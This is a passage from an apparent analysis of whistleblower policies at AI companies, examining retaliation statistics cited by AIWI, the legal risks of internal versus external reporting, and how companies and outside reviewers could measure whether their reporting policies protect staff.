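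The second figure, 95 percent, is harder to trace. AIWI attributed it to the SEC in December 2025. A month later, it wrote that internal whistleblowers account for "over 90%" of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. It attributed that figure to research by a team including Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer who leads the National Whistleblower Center. The two versions differ in percentage, source and the group of cases they cover, so the exact number is not a sound basis for a decision.

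Even a well-sourced 95 percent would not give the risk of reporting internally, because it depends on how many people report that way. Suppose 1,000 workers report a concern and 100 of them suffer retaliation, 95 of whom had reported internally first. The risk depends entirely on how the 1,000 divide:

| Workers who reported internally first | Risk for them | Risk for those who went straight outside |
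|---|---|---|
| 750 | 12.7% | 2% |
| 950 | 10% | 10% |
| 990 | 9.6% | 50% |

The 95 percent figure is consistent with internal reporting being much more dangerous, equally dangerous or much safer. The SEC's 75 percent doesn't belong in the first column, because award recipients are a small and unusual group. *Call on AI Companies*, the post that launched AIWI's campaign, also predicts that AI workers will try internal channels first, but nobody has counted how many do.

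There is good reason to think internal reports carry a particular risk, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know or suspect exists. The National Whistleblower Center generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. AIWI also points to the Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), which held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't protect people who have not reported to the SEC.

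That advice suits securities fraud better than AI safety. SB 53 protects internal reports to the right person, employees in New York are usually expected to try telling their employer before going to a public body, and the European Court of Human Rights looks more favourably on people who reported internally first. An AI worker who skips internal reporting to avoid retaliation could therefore lose legal protection. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, which is safer than following a general rule about whether to report internally first.

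### What would show that a policy works

A company could publish how many reports and retaliation complaints it received each year, what they were about, how many it investigated or reviewed, and what it changed as a result. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports made through the law's anonymous channel, so they already have much of this information.

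Counts of reports and retaliation complaints are easy to misread on their own. Few reports could mean that a company is safe or that its staff are afraid, and retaliation complaints could rise because managers are behaving worse or because people have begun to trust the complaints process. Anonymous surveys could help to tell these explanations apart if staff are asked whether they know about the reporting channel, whether they have had a concern they didn't report, and why.

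A company could check whether its policy protects people who report safety concerns by comparing what happens to them with what happens to similar colleagues. Suppose 40 people report concerns in a year and eight of them leave within 12 months, while 10 percent of colleagues with similar jobs and appraisals leave. At that rate, about four of the 40 would be expected to leave, and eight or more would leave by chance only about 4 percent of the time. The company should therefore look for a cause, which might be retaliation or disagreement with the company's decision. The comparison should also include pay, promotions, computing allowances and project assignments, since insiders expect the harm to be subtle.

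Publishing the number of complaints can compromise privacy when the number is small. If a company reports one complaint from its biosecurity team, everyone on the team may know who made it. Companies could combine several years of complaints or publish ranges, and let an outside reviewer see the exact figures.

The reviewer should choose which files to read and speak to the people who made reports without the company present. It should look for people who stopped getting good assignments after a report, even if they never complained of retaliation, and it should be free to publish its conclusions. Anthropic's written policy comes closest to this. AIWI quotes it as promising to check compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews", without details of what a reviewer would examine. AIWI also says that Anthropic has informally given METR, a non-profit that evaluates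 AI models, some information about how its reporting channel is used.

OpenAI's 2026 policy contains no comparable commitment. At OpenAI, an outside reviewer could start with the people who raised AI safety concerns, because those are the reports that the company doesn't formally investigate and for which it promises no date for an update.
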